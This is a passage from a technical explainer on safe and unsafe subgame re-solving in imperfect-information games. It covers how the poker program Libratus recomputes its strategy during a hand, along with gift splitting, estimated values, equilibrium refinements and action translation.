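where the sum runs over Player 1's own decisions on the path to $I$. Player 1 gives away 50 cents by playing a heads coin that the blueprint makes worthless, and gives away nothing by playing a tails coin. The alternative payoff for heads therefore rises from 0 to 50 cents, and the reach margins are $2h-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $2t-\tfrac{1}{2}$. They are equal when Player 2 guesses each side half of the time. Player 1 then wins 25 cents on average, by selling heads coins and breaking even on tails coins. Brown and Sandholm call this version Reach-Maxmargin, and the one built on Resolve is Reach-Resolve.

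Reach solving is harder than it looks because a gift can be used only once. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of Coin Toss that adds a second coin, visible to both players. If Player 1 chooses Play, this coin determines which of two identical guessing games they enter. Under the blueprint, Player 2 guesses heads and tails equally often in both games. Playing is therefore worth 0 whether Player 1's coin lands heads or tails, and Player 1's best response, which sells whenever that coin lands heads, wins 25 cents on average.

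Suppose Player 2 re-solves only one of the guessing games and always guesses tails there. A heads coin then earns a dollar in that game and nothing in the other, so playing it is worth 50 cents, the same as selling it. A tails coin loses 50 cents whether Player 1 plays or sells it, so Player 1's average falls to zero. But a program that re-solves whatever game it reaches would also always guess tails in the other guessing game. Playing a heads coin would then be worth a full dollar, and Player 1 would again win 25 cents on average. If selling a tails coin were free instead of costing 50 cents, Player 1 would average 50 cents, twice as much as against the blueprint.

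The solution is to divide the gift among the subgames. If each guessing game lets the value of a heads coin rise by at most 50 cents, then playing a heads coin can never be worth more than 50 cents. More generally, the increases that a program allows across all subgames, each multiplied by the chance of reaching that subgame, must not add up to more than the original gift.

This rule is cautious in poker because the flop leads to 1,755 different subgames, even after merging equivalent suits. Many subgames don't benefit from their share of the gift, while others would benefit from far more. Brown and Sandholm also tried multiplying the gifts, which usually improved results but gives up the guarantee. In one flop-only game, the best factor was about 1,000, but a factor of 100,000 gave worse results than using no gifts.

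A gift may also turn out smaller than Player 2 assumed. In the full Coin Toss game, Player 2 would also re-solve the subgame after Sell. If that lowered the value of selling heads from 50 to 25 cents, the gift would be half what Player 2 had assumed. The strategy would still be no worse than the blueprint, since Player 1 could already make 50 cents with heads, but some of the expected improvement would be lost. To avoid this, Brown and Sandholm count only gifts that re-solving cannot reduce, by comparing Player 1's choice with actions that end the game immediately, such as folding. With this restriction, exploitability falls by at least the reach margin times $\pi_{-1}(I)$ whenever Player 1's best response enters the subgame with hand $I$. If selling ends the game at once, the 25-cent drop in Coin Toss equals this minimum, which is half of a 50-cent margin.

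### Better targets than the blueprint

Resolve, Maxmargin and Reach solving all start from what Player 1 could earn against the blueprint, so a bad blueprint gives them bad targets. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an extreme example using rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 picks in secret, and Player 2's blueprint is to play rock every time. Scissors always loses to rock, so its alternative payoff is −1. Player 2 can keep scissors from earning more than −1 only by always playing rock. Resolve and Maxmargin therefore both return the blueprint unchanged, even though Player 1 can beat it every time by playing paper.

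The alternative payoffs don't have to come from the blueprint. Let $\sigma_2^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that Player 2 could reach by changing only what happens inside the subgames. Suppose somebody told Player 2 what each of Player 1's hands can earn against $\sigma_2^*$, without revealing $\sigma_2^*$ itself. With these values as the alternative payoffs, the argument for safety goes through as before, and the new strategy is no more exploitable than $\sigma_2^*$. In rock-paper-scissors the three values are all 0, and only the equal mix of gestures keeps every one of them there. In Coin Toss, they are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails. Resolve then requires $h \ge 1/4$ and $t \ge 3/4$, which leaves exactly one strategy, guessing heads 25% of the time. (Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper at one point prints this mix the wrong way round, as 75% heads, but its own earlier calculation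 gives 25%.)

The table shows the results of Coin Toss under each method. All amounts are in dollars, and the last column gives the most Player 1 can win on average in the whole game.

| Player 2's strategy after Play | Alternative payoffs (heads, tails) | Guesses heads | Playing heads earns | Playing tails earns | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | none | 50%, with 25% forfeits | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
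| Unsafe re-solving | none | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Resolve | 0, 0.50 | 50% to 75% | −0.50 to 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 0, 0.50 | 62.5% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Resolve with true equilibrium values | 0.50, −0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

A real program doesn't have the values in the last row, but it may be able to estimate them from a rough solution of the game, which can contain fairly good values even when its strategies are poor. Brown and Sandholm checked this on a form of hold'em that ends after the flop and is small enough to solve. They solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game. An opponent could beat the resulting strategies for the two positions by 112 and 21 mbb/hand, but the estimate of the better position's winnings was 35 mbb/hand, close to the 37 or so that it wins in perfect play.

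Each hand's estimated value comes from Player 1's best response to the blueprint within the blueprint's own abstraction. This restriction keeps Player 1 from exploiting mistakes that exist only because the abstraction is coarse and that re-solving will probably repair.

If every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value against $\sigma_2^*$, then re-solving with Maxmargin gives a strategy with

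$$\text{exp}(\sigma_2') \le \text{exp}(\sigma_2^*) + 2\Delta.$$

The two $\Delta$s have separate causes. If Player 2 played $\sigma_2^*$, no hand would earn more than $\Delta$ above its estimate. Maxmargin does at least as well by this measure, so the same limit holds under the new strategy. The estimate may itself be $\Delta$ too high, so each hand can earn at most $2\Delta$ more than it would against $\sigma_2^*$. Working backwards through the game, as before, gives the same $2\Delta$ limit for the whole game.

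Player 2 gives up the guarantee of never doing worse than the blueprint. Suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are 40 cents for heads and −40 cents for tails, so both are off by 10 cents. Player 2 will then guess heads 30% of the time. Player 1 can sell heads for 50 cents and lose only 40 cents with tails, for an average gain of 5 cents, far less than the 50 cents possible against the blueprint. But if the blueprint had already guessed heads 25% of the time, re-solving would have made an unbeatable strategy beatable. Using best-response values as the alternative payoffs would have prevented this.

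The trade is usually worth making when the blueprint is rough. The safe methods were known three years before Libratus, but according to Brown and Sandholm, nobody used them in practice because they lost to unsafe re-solving when programs played each other. Brown and Sandholm blame the best-response values, which are upper bounds on what the opponent should earn and tend to make play too conservative. In nearly all their tests on small poker games, using estimates instead lowered exploitability further. A program can also combine the two approaches by using estimates and keeping the original Resolve conditions as additional constraints.

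Using estimates creates a new problem because safe methods treat them as exact limits. Brown and Sandholm give an example in which two hands have estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy would hold them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. The second looks far better given that the estimates are rough, but a safe method picks the first because the second lets one hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. This problem affects Maxmargin more than Resolve. Although the $2\Delta$ theorem is about Maxmargin, Resolve did far better with estimates in practice.

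Brown and Sandholm make the alternative payoffs random, which they call distributional alternative payoffs. In this version of the gadget game, each payoff comes from a bell curve around the estimate, and Player 1 sees it before deciding whether to enter, but Player 2 doesn't. If a hand's value slightly exceeds its estimate, Player 1 now enters only slightly more often. With a very narrow curve, the method becomes Resolve. With a very wide one, Player 2 tries to maximize the sum of the margins, even if some are negative. They set the width for each hand to the gap between its value in the blueprint and its true best-response value, so the solver relies less on the blueprint for hands where the blueprint is less reliable.

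### Choosing among the solutions

Even with fixed alternative payoffs, a gadget game can have more than one solution. In the Resolve version of Coin Toss, every mix from 50% to 75% heads is a solution. These solutions are all worth the same within the gadget game, but in the full game some let Player 1 win twice as much as others. Kubíček and colleagues show that gadget games generally have infinitely many equilibria, and that which one a program uses can make a large difference.

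The reason is that Player 1 can keep some hands out of the subgame. If the alternative payoff for a hand is at least as good as entering, Player 1 can always take it, so it doesn't matter how well Player 2 would have played against that hand. But the real game has no alternative payoff, and the same hand may reach the subgame often.

Kubíček and colleagues disprove the long-held view that Maxmargin is better than Resolve. Every Maxmargin solution is also a Resolve solution, but Maxmargin can exclude the best one. In one of their games, Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 2 wins a dollar for naming the same side, wins nothing for naming the other, and loses a dollar by forfeiting. Player 2 should name each side half of the time, for an average of 50 cents. The blueprint forfeits half of the time and names heads the other half. Maxmargin's only solution is to name heads 75% of the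 time and tails 25%, which averages just 25 cents against an opponent who always picks tails. Resolve allows the ideal mix, although it also allows the blueprint.

Maxmargin measures each improvement relative to the blueprint. The blueprint in this example does 50 cents better against heads than against tails, and Maxmargin raises both by the same amount, so the new strategy keeps that 50-cent gap. The table shows the same effect in Coin Toss, where the best Resolve solution lets Player 1 win 25 cents and Maxmargin allows 37.5. This may explain why DeepStack's developers had seen better results with Resolve in early experiments, which researchers had attributed to errors in the program's estimated values.

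Kubíček and colleagues propose keeping the gadget game but accepting only some of its solutions. They require Player 1 to enter with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and call the limit of the solutions as that fraction shrinks to zero a gadget game sequential equilibrium. The forced entry gives Player 2 a reason to play well against every hand, which rules out forfeiting. They prove that for any ordinary solution, some equilibrium of this kind does at least as well against each of Player 1's hands. They make a small change to CFR, mixing a little forced entry into Player 1's opening choice in each iteration. This barely slows each iteration, but CFR may take more iterations to converge.

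The result depends on the prior, which is Kubíček and colleagues' term for how often Player 1 has to enter with one hand compared with another. They suggest taking it from the blueprint, so that hands that reach the subgame more often under the blueprint count for more. Unsafe re-solving is unsafe because it makes this same assumption about the opponent's range, but here the assumption only affects which of the already safe solutions is selected.

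The resulting strategy can still be poor. Player 1's blueprint in Coin Toss plays heads coins more often than tails coins, so this prior makes Player 2 guess heads as often as Resolve permits, which is 75% of the time. Player 2 stops forfeiting and wins 12.5 cents a game against a Player 1 who follows the blueprint, but still loses 50 cents a game against a perfect opponent. Whether the blueprint is a good prior in more realistic games has to be tested by experiment.

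The experiments used small versions of three games: Leduc hold'em, liar's dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards in secret to win a series of prizes. For each game, Kubíček and colleagues took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They re-solved every subgame from a fixed point on, with 5,000 iterations of CFR, and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy. They tested each gadget game with no prior, with an equal prior for every hand, and with the blueprint as the prior.

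Adding a prior never made the result more exploitable and often helped. In the best cases, it cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary CFR. Resolve gained more from the prior than Maxmargin did. Maxmargin often gave the better strategy without a prior, but Resolve overtook it in Leduc hold'em with one. Unsafe re-solving did well when the blueprint was poor and got worse as the blueprint improved. Where unsafe re-solving did well, Resolve with the blueprint prior was about as good, and it could never be worse than the blueprint.

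They also had the methods play each other in somewhat larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, where each method looked only a short way ahead and estimated the value of what followed. Unsafe re-solving did well in Goofspiel but poorly in liar's dice, and Maxmargin did the reverse. Resolve with the blueprint prior did well in both games, even against its toughest opponent. They have not yet tried the refinement on Texas hold'em or combined it with gifts.

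## How does Libratus recompute its strategy during a hand?

Libratus plays the preflop and the flop from its blueprint. When a hand reaches the turn, Libratus solves the rest of the hand, then re-solves what remains after every later bet or raise by the opponent. Each solution becomes the blueprint for the next one, which is why Brown and Sandholm call the method nested.

The cards, bet sizes and values in the hand below are made up, but the steps follow *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* and its supplement, where Brown and Sandholm give the algorithm in pseudocode.

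### Reaching the turn

Libratus is the dealer and holds the ace of hearts and the nine of clubs. It raises to 250 before the flop, and the opponent calls. The flop is the king of spades, the nine of diamonds and the four of clubs. The opponent checks, Libratus bets 250 and the opponent calls. The turn is the seven of hearts. The pot is now 1,000 chips, each player has 19,500 left, and the opponent acts first.

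Someone who sees only the four public cards can't rule out any of the other 48, so each player may hold any of 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 hands. The blueprint groups turn hands into buckets, but the new subgame keeps all 1,128 distinct. Libratus proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of hands, use the blueprint to work out how likely the players were to get here with them. The players can't hold the same card, which leaves 1,167,480 pairs.
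2. Lay out everything that can happen from here to the end of the hand, with a few bet sizes at each decision. In this example they are half the pot, the whole pot and all-in.
3. Solve the result with CFR+.

Libratus runs 1,000 iterations of CFR+ if the players have put at most 1,600 chips into the pot between them, as they have here, and 1,900 otherwise. Larger pots get more iterations because they matter more and because each iteration takes less time, as fewer bets fit into the remaining stacks. Each iteration covers all the hands the opponent might hold, whereas the Monte Carlo CFR that produced the blueprint deals one at random.

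The solution also covers every hand that Libratus might hold, because the opponent can't see the ace and the nine, and how often Libratus should bet with them depends on which other hands it would bet with. Libratus then looks up what to do with its actual hand. In the match against professionals, each game ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer, and Libratus took 13 seconds per hand on average. The professionals could draw conclusions from its timing, so Brown and Sandholm had to make sure the timing didn't depend on its cards.

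This first solve is unsafe, which the paper mentions in an endnote rather than the main text. Step 1 takes the opponent's range from the blueprint, and step 3 doesn't let the opponent change it. Libratus solves this way to save storage. A safe method needs an alternative payoff for every opposing hand at the start of every turn subgame, and according to the supplement, storing those values would have made the blueprint about fifty times larger. An unsafe solve needs only the strategy for the first two rounds. Brown and Sandholm had also found in medium-sized experiments that unsafe solving was competitive in matches and usually had low exploitability.

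Using an unsafe solve at the start of the turn is still risky. If the opponent calls flop bets with more weak hands than the blueprint does, Libratus starts the turn with the wrong range for the opponent. Later solves use safe methods, but they measure the opponent's gains against this first solution, so they can't be relied on to correct a mistake in it.

Libratus re-solves before the turn only when no further bets or raises are possible. If the opponent goes all-in on the flop, for example, Libratus only has to choose between calling and folding, and the rest of the game is small enough to solve for the exact amount bet.

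### Looking ahead to the end

Every branch of the turn subgame ends in a fold or a showdown, and the rules of poker determine what each player wins or loses there. If the opponent bets 500 and Libratus folds, Libratus loses the 500 chips it put in before the turn. If both players check until the end, the player with the better hand wins 500. If Libratus calls a bet of 1,000 on the turn and both players check the river, the player with the better hand wins 1,500. If Libratus calls an all-in bet on the turn, neither player has any decisions left, and the solver averages the result over the 44 possible river cards.

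Solving all the way down like this is full lookahead. A chess program usually stops after some number of moves and estimates who stands better, and its play can only be as good as those estimates. Libratus needs no estimates of later play inside its subgames. (It does need them at the top, for the alternative payoffs.)

The disadvantage is size. Suppose that each betting round allows at most two bets or raises, that every one of them can have any of $n$ sizes, and that the players never run out of chips. A round can then finish without a fold in

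$$1 + 2n + 2n^2$$

ways. The 1 is for two checks, $2n$ counts the single bets that either player might make and the other call, and $2n^2$ counts a bet, a raise and a call. With three sizes that makes 25 ways, and with ten sizes 221. Over the turn and river together, three sizes give 625 ways to reach a showdown and ten give 48,841, for each possible river card. Going from three sizes to ten therefore makes this part of the tree 78 times larger.

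Starting to solve on the flop would add another betting round and another unknown card. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) say in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that solving during play required too much computation for Libratus in the first half of the game.

### Responding to an off-tree bet

The opponent now bets 750, or three quarters of the pot. The tree contains bets of 500 and 1,000 but nothing in between. Libratus doesn't round the bet to one of them. It builds a second subgame that starts just after a bet of exactly 750:

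1. For each hand the opponent might hold, look up in the last solution what that hand was worth just before the bet. This is what it could have earned from the best action already in the tree.
2. Make that value the hand's alternative payoff. The best action can differ from hand to hand.
3. Build the gadget game from these payoffs, with the 750 chips already in the pot. If the opponent enters the subgame, Libratus can fold, call or raise, and play continues to the end of the hand with a few bet sizes as before.
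4. Solve this game with CFR+, this time with 1,900 iterations because the pot holds 1,750 chips.
5. Use the solution from here on, and treat it as the blueprint if the opponent bets again.

The aim is for the opponent to gain nothing, with any hand, by picking a bet size that Libratus hadn't prepared for. The table shows the calculation for three of the opponent's hands. Values are the chips the opponent can expect to win from the turn onwards, including the 1,000 already in the pot.

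| Opponent's hand | Check | Bet 500 | Bet 1,000 | All-in | Alternative payoff | Bet 750, after re-solving | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen of diamonds | 640 | 700 | 690 | 450 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Eight and six of spades | 290 | 310 | 330 | 100 | 330 | 325 | 5 |
| Three and two of diamonds | 30 | 10 | 0 | −200 | 30 | −20 | 50 |

The last column shows the gift from the previous section, the amount an opponent with this hand gave up by betting 750. Libratus keeps a running total of these gifts for every hand and adds it to that hand's alternative payoff the next time it re-solves. Calling on the flop with a three and a two was probably also a mistake, but Libratus doesn't count it because the totals start at zero right after the unsafe solve.

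Suppose Libratus follows the solution and calls with its pair of nines. The pot grows to 2,500, each player has 18,750 left, and the river is the jack of clubs. The last solution already covers every river card, so Libratus doesn't have to solve anything yet. If the opponent checks, Libratus uses that solution to choose its action.

If the opponent bets 1,100 instead, Libratus builds a third subgame. With five public cards, each player has 1,081 possible hands. The alternative payoffs are the river values from the second solution plus the gifts, which add 50 chips for the three and two of diamonds. Libratus's own range now also reflects its call on the turn, because it would have folded or raised there with some hands. It solves the subgame and picks an action at random using the solution's probabilities for its hand, such as calling 70% of the time. A call leads to the showdown. If Libratus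 raised and the opponent raised again, it would solve a fourth time.

Libratus would also have solved a new subgame after a bet of 500 on the turn, even though the first solution contains a response to that bet. In *Libratus* (2017), a short paper that accompanied a demonstration of the program, Brown and Sandholm explain that the method requires a new solve only after off-tree bets, but that in practice Libratus does one after every bet.

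### Where to start the new subgame

The second subgame in the example begins after the bet of 750. Brown and Sandholm call this the inexpensive method. In the expensive method, the subgame begins one step earlier, before the opponent acts. The program adds 750 to the list of bets and recomputes its responses to all of them, including the check and the other three bets that the opponent did not choose.

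An unsafe solve has to start before the bet, even though this takes more computation. Starting after the bet would require knowing how often the opponent bets 750 with each hand, and the blueprint doesn't include these frequencies because the bet isn't in it. When the solve starts before the bet, the solver computes them. If the opponent's first action of the hand is off-tree, the program has to recompute its strategy for the whole game.

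Safe methods work with either starting point, because the gadget game can be built without knowing how often the opponent makes the bet. For all its safe solves, Libratus uses the method that requires less computation. In Brown and Sandholm's test on a small poker game, the other method's extra computation brought no improvement.

Libratus could instead have taken the blueprint's response to a nearby bet, calculated how much each hand could earn against it by betting 750, and used those amounts as the alternative payoffs. This would have kept the formal guarantee. But the calculation can be slow, and the amounts would have been poor targets because responses borrowed from a nearby bet are easy to exploit.

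### How safe the later solves are

In the match, Libratus used what the previous section called Reach-Resolve, with estimated values. The supplement's description and pseudocode have the opponent choose between an alternative payoff and the subgame, as in Resolve, and the alternative payoffs are estimates with gifts added. These payoffs are fixed numbers, unlike the random ones that Brown and Sandholm tried in smaller games. The paper's main theorem is about a version of Maxmargin, which Libratus did not use in the match.

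As the supplement describes Libratus, the first solve on the turn has no guarantee of doing at least as well as the precomputed strategy, and later solves lose this guarantee because they use estimated values. Brown and Sandholm therefore overstate the case in the demonstration paper when they write that the solver guarantees a result at least that good.

The proof that Resolve is safe relies on the program being able to fall back on its blueprint inside the subgame. After an off-tree bet, such as 750, the program has no blueprint to fall back on and may be unable to hold every hand to its alternative payoff. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge in their paper on subgame solving that they relax the guarantee for such bets. How exploitable the response is then depends on how close the alternative payoffs are to what the opponent could earn against the best possible strategy.

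### Why a few bet sizes can be enough

Brown and Sandholm find that the alternative payoffs are usually close enough if the tree contains a small number of nearly optimal actions. A simplified river game shows why. The opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which always beats Libratus, or a weak one, which always loses. The opponent can check, which leads straight to a showdown, or bet $x$ times the pot, after which Libratus calls with probability $c$ and otherwise folds. Counting in pots, a bet with each hand earns the opponent

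$$\text{strong: } 1 + xc, \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } 1 - (1+x)\,c.$$

Against a bet of $x$ times the pot, Libratus should call with probability $1/(1+x)$, which makes a bluff worth zero. If it called less often, every bluff would make money, and if it called more often, the opponent could stop bluffing and collect more with strong hands. It should call a half-pot bet two thirds of the time and a pot-sized bet half of the time. A strong hand then earns 1.33 pots by betting half the pot and 1.5 by betting the whole pot.

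Suppose the tree contains only these two bets and the check, and the opponent bets three quarters of the pot. The alternative payoffs are 1.5 for a strong hand and 0 for a weak one. To keep both hands from gaining, Libratus needs

$$1 + 0.75c \le 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 1.75c \le 0,$$

so it can call with any probability between 57% and 67%. The correct answer for this bet, 1/1.75, is the lower end of that range. The rest of the range is harmless too, because the opponent could already earn 1.5 pots by betting the whole pot. Nobody had to prepare a response to a three-quarter-pot bet in advance. The solver only needed to know what the opponent could have earned otherwise.

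Removing the pot-sized bet from the tree lowers the strong hand's alternative payoff to 1.33. To hold it there, Libratus may call at most 44% of the time, but it must still call 57% of the time to stop the bluffs. No strategy does both, so the solver must let one of the hands exceed its target. In this small game, it lets the strong hand exceed its target by about a tenth of a pot and arrives at a calling rate of 57%, which happens to be correct. With a thousand hands and more betting to come, a target that is too low can lead the program to defend too much against some hands and leave others able to profit.

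A short list of bet sizes also restricts Libratus's own bets. If the roles in the simplified game were reversed and Libratus could bet only half the pot, its strong hands would earn 1.33 pots, compared with 1.5 for a pot-sized bet and nearly 2 for a very large one. Re-solving after the opponent's bets doesn't help, because it adds the opponent's bet sizes to the tree but no new ones for Libratus.

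The best bet sizes also vary by situation. Li, Fang and Huang (2024), in *RL-CFR*, argue that fixed lists of sizes hurt performance, and they use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to choose the sizes for each situation. The agent in *Student of Games* instead has a single bet size, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot at the start of each hand.

The demonstration paper describes the bet sizes in Libratus's subgames as "dense", though they are few compared with the nearly 20,000 amounts that a player can legally bet.

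Because Libratus chooses its bet sizes during play, it can also vary them. At the first solve of each hand, it picks a random percentage between 0 and 8 and raises or lowers all its bet sizes by that percentage for the rest of the hand. A half-pot bet can be anything from 46% to 54% of the pot. (The percentage in the example above was zero.) Brown and Sandholm did this to make opponents continually adapt to new sizes. A program that plays from a precomputed strategy can't easily vary its sizes this way, since it would need a separate solution for every set of sizes.

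### The alternative: action translation

Earlier programs responded to off-tree bets with action translation. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) describes rounding the bet to the closest size in the tree as the most popular method at the time.

An opponent who knows about the rounding can exploit it. In the simplified river game, suppose a program has responses only for bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bluffs with 76% of the pot. The program rounds the bet up to the whole pot and so calls half of the time. The bluff wins the pot half of the time and loses 0.76 pots the other half. Its average profit is 0.12 pots, or 120 chips in a pot of 1,000, compared with zero against the correct response.

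An opponent with a strong hand can profit when the program rounds a bet down. If the program's strategy includes only bets of one pot and four pots, it will treat a bet of 2.4 pots as a one-pot bet and call half the time, so the opponent wins 2.2 pots on average. Against correct calling, the opponent would average less than 2 pots with any bet size.

Choosing between the two neighbouring sizes at random makes this harder to exploit. The best-known rule of this kind is the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013). Let $x$ be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the solved game. The program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

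$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)},$$

and as $B$ otherwise. For the bet of 750 into a pot of 1,000, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, this gives

$$f(0.75) = \frac{0.25 \times 1.5}{0.5 \times 1.75} = \frac{3}{7}.$$

The program would treat the bet as 500 about 43% of the time and as 1,000 about 57% of the time.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it produces the correct calling frequency in the simplified river game. The right frequencies are 2/3 against a half-pot bet and 1/2 against a pot-sized one. Mixing them in the proportions 3/7 and 4/7 gives 4/7, which is exactly $1/(1+0.75)$. The same holds for any $A$, $B$ and $x$, since $f$ is the solution of

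$$\frac{f}{1+A} + \frac{1-f}{1+B} = \frac{1}{1+x}.$$

The rule doesn't correct the errors in pot size and opponent range described earlier, and it can give odd results for small bets. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the program's nearest sizes are a check and a quarter of the pot. The program then treats the bet as a check one time in six.

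Adding bet sizes to the blueprint doesn't reliably improve translation either. Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases in which a program performed better when they replaced an optimal action in its abstraction with a worse one.

Translation can cause very large losses even when a program is otherwise nearly unbeatable. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested a program that played with stacks of 100 big blinds. It kept every card distinct but simplified the betting to fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Against an opponent limited to the same bets, it could lose at most 90 mbb/hand. Lisý and Bowling then tested it against an attacking program that could use 56 bet sizes on the turn and river. The attacker searches for good counter-moves but does not find the perfect counter-strategy. It won 2,403 mbb/hand when the target rounded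 bets to the nearest size it knew, and 1,981 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 224, when the target chose between sizes at random.

The attack worked even with only five bet sizes: the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. With these, it won 1,849 mbb/hand from the version that rounded to the nearest size. Since the attacking program had lost 536 mbb/hand when limited to the target's own bet sizes, nearly all of its winnings must have come from off-tree bets.

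Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, compares random translation to "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and considers methods based on abstraction mostly obsolete. However, *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) describes abstraction, solving and translation as the prevailing approach to games too large to solve directly. In Brown and Sandholm's own test, re-solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of ten compared with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Libratus still rounds most off-tree bets on the preflop and flop, where solving the rest of the hand would take too much computation.

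## Why does Libratus play the first two betting rounds from a precomputed strategy?

Libratus solves every subgame to the end of the hand, so re-solving takes more computation when more of the hand is left. On the turn, only the river card is still to come, and it can be any of 48 cards. On the flop, there are 49 possible turn cards and then 48 possible river cards, which makes 2,352 sequences. At the start of the hand, there are also 22,100 possible flops.

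Each extra round also multiplies the number of betting sequences. With three bet sizes and at most two bets or raises, a round can finish without a fold in 25 ways (see the previous section). The table applies the same count to earlier starting points.

| Solving starts | Sequences of public cards to come | Betting sequences that reach a showdown | Size compared with the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the turn | 48 | 625 | 1 |
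| On the flop | 2,352 | 15,625 | 1,225 |
| Before the flop | 51,979,200 | 390,625 | about 677 million |

The figure in the last row is approximate because the blinds slightly change the first betting round. Merging equivalent suits on the flop would reduce that figure to about 54 million. Even then, a computer that solves a turn subgame in ten seconds would need more than three hours to solve one from the flop and about 17 years to solve one from the start of the hand.

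Using fewer bet sizes would shrink the flop subgame, but not enough. With one size instead of three, a round can still finish in 5 ways, and the flop subgame is about ten times as large as the turn subgame with three sizes. Libratus would also have to group hands into buckets. The blueprint uses many bet sizes and no buckets before the turn, so a flop strategy computed in a few seconds would be cruder than the one it replaced. Brown and Sandholm conclude that re-solving in most of these situations would probably not have improved on the blueprint. They report no experiment on this in their main paper, and their conclusion applies only to solving to the end of the hand. DeepStack re-solves in the early rounds by looking a short way ahead and estimating the rest with neural networks, and later programs search those rounds in other ways.

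Precomputing, by contrast, is harder for the late rounds. A precomputed strategy needs an entry for every combination of cards a player can face after every possible sequence of bets, and there are far fewer of both early in a hand. A blueprint can therefore keep every hand distinct in the first two rounds.

In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, the summary of a 2017 talk, Sandholm says re-solving starts in any round where the pot is large enough, and on the turn at the latest. The match used a narrower rule, under which a large pot was not enough to start re-solving while anyone could still bet or raise.

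### The blueprint's two jobs

Before the turn, Libratus plays directly from the blueprint, with adjusted probabilities. CFR often leaves a small probability on a bad action because it hasn't run long enough to remove it. Earlier programs dropped such actions, which helps against opponents who don't adapt but makes a program more predictable and so more exploitable. In the first two rounds, Libratus uses what Brown and Sandholm describe as a more robust form of this technique.

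Libratus never plays the blueprint on the turn or river, so Brown and Sandholm consider it acceptable for the blueprint to be coarse in those rounds. It is used there only to supply the ranges and values that re-solving needs.

According to the main paper, Libratus uses the turn and river part of the blueprint only to estimate these values. In the match, it used them less directly, because its first solve on the turn was unsafe and took only ranges from the blueprint.

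The late part of the blueprint also matters during training. Whether CFR learns to call a flop bet with a pair of nines depends on how much the pair wins on the turn and river. If the blueprint's coarse version of those rounds overvalues the pair, the blueprint will call too often on the flop. Libratus will then make the same mistake in play and start the turn with too many weak pairs in its range.

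The blueprint therefore needs accurate values in the late rounds more than it needs good play, and its play there was unremarkable. When Libratus played whole hands from the unadjusted blueprint, it lost to Brown and Sandholm's previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand.

### How a poor strategy can give good values

An earlier section mentioned Brown and Sandholm's rough solution to a form of hold'em that ends after the flop. Its estimate of the better position's winnings was 35 mbb/hand, close to the true 37, although a perfect opponent could beat its strategy for the worse position by 112 mbb/hand and its strategy for the better position by 21. From these two losses alone, we could conclude only that the better position is worth between −21 and 112 mbb/hand.

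In equilibrium, the worse position loses 37 mbb/hand and the better one wins 37. The two rough strategies are therefore exploitable by about 75 and 58 mbb/hand. Both figures are above the 50 mbb/hand that professionals consider a sizable margin, while the estimate of the value is off by only 2 mbb/hand.

The estimate can be this good because both players in the abstraction have similar limits. Each loses some value by being unable to tell certain hands apart, and these losses partly cancel. A perfect opponent in the full game doesn't have these limits, so nothing offsets the abstract strategy's mistakes.

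A variation on Coin Toss shows the effect. Before each game, both players learn which side of the coin is lucky. Player 1 gains 50 cents by selling a coin that landed on its lucky side and loses 50 cents by selling one that landed on the other side. Each side is lucky half of the time. As before, Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time when heads is lucky and 75% of the time when tails is lucky. Player 1 then wins nothing on average, whichever side is lucky.

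Now put the two versions in one bucket, so that neither player can tell them apart. Selling is worth 0 on average for either side of the coin. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, Player 1 can win

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\;1-2q)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\;2q-1)=\left|q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

so Player 2 guesses heads half of the time and Player 1 again wins nothing. The abstraction gives exactly the right value for the game. But a Player 1 who does know which side is lucky can win 25 cents a game against this strategy, in both versions.

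The same example also shows that an accurate value for the whole game isn't enough for re-solving, which requires a value for each hand. These can be wrong even when their average is right. In the bucketed game, playing a heads coin appears to be worth 0, but in the equilibrium of the real game it is worth 50 cents when heads is lucky and −50 cents when tails is lucky. The bound of $2\Delta$ on the damage from estimated values depends on the largest error for any hand, which the comparison of 35 with 37 doesn't measure. Brown and Sandholm's tests of estimated values on small poker games are better evidence.

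### Building the blueprint

Brown and Sandholm built the blueprint by reducing the game from 10^161 decision points to about 10^12 and then solving the smaller game with a form of Monte Carlo CFR.

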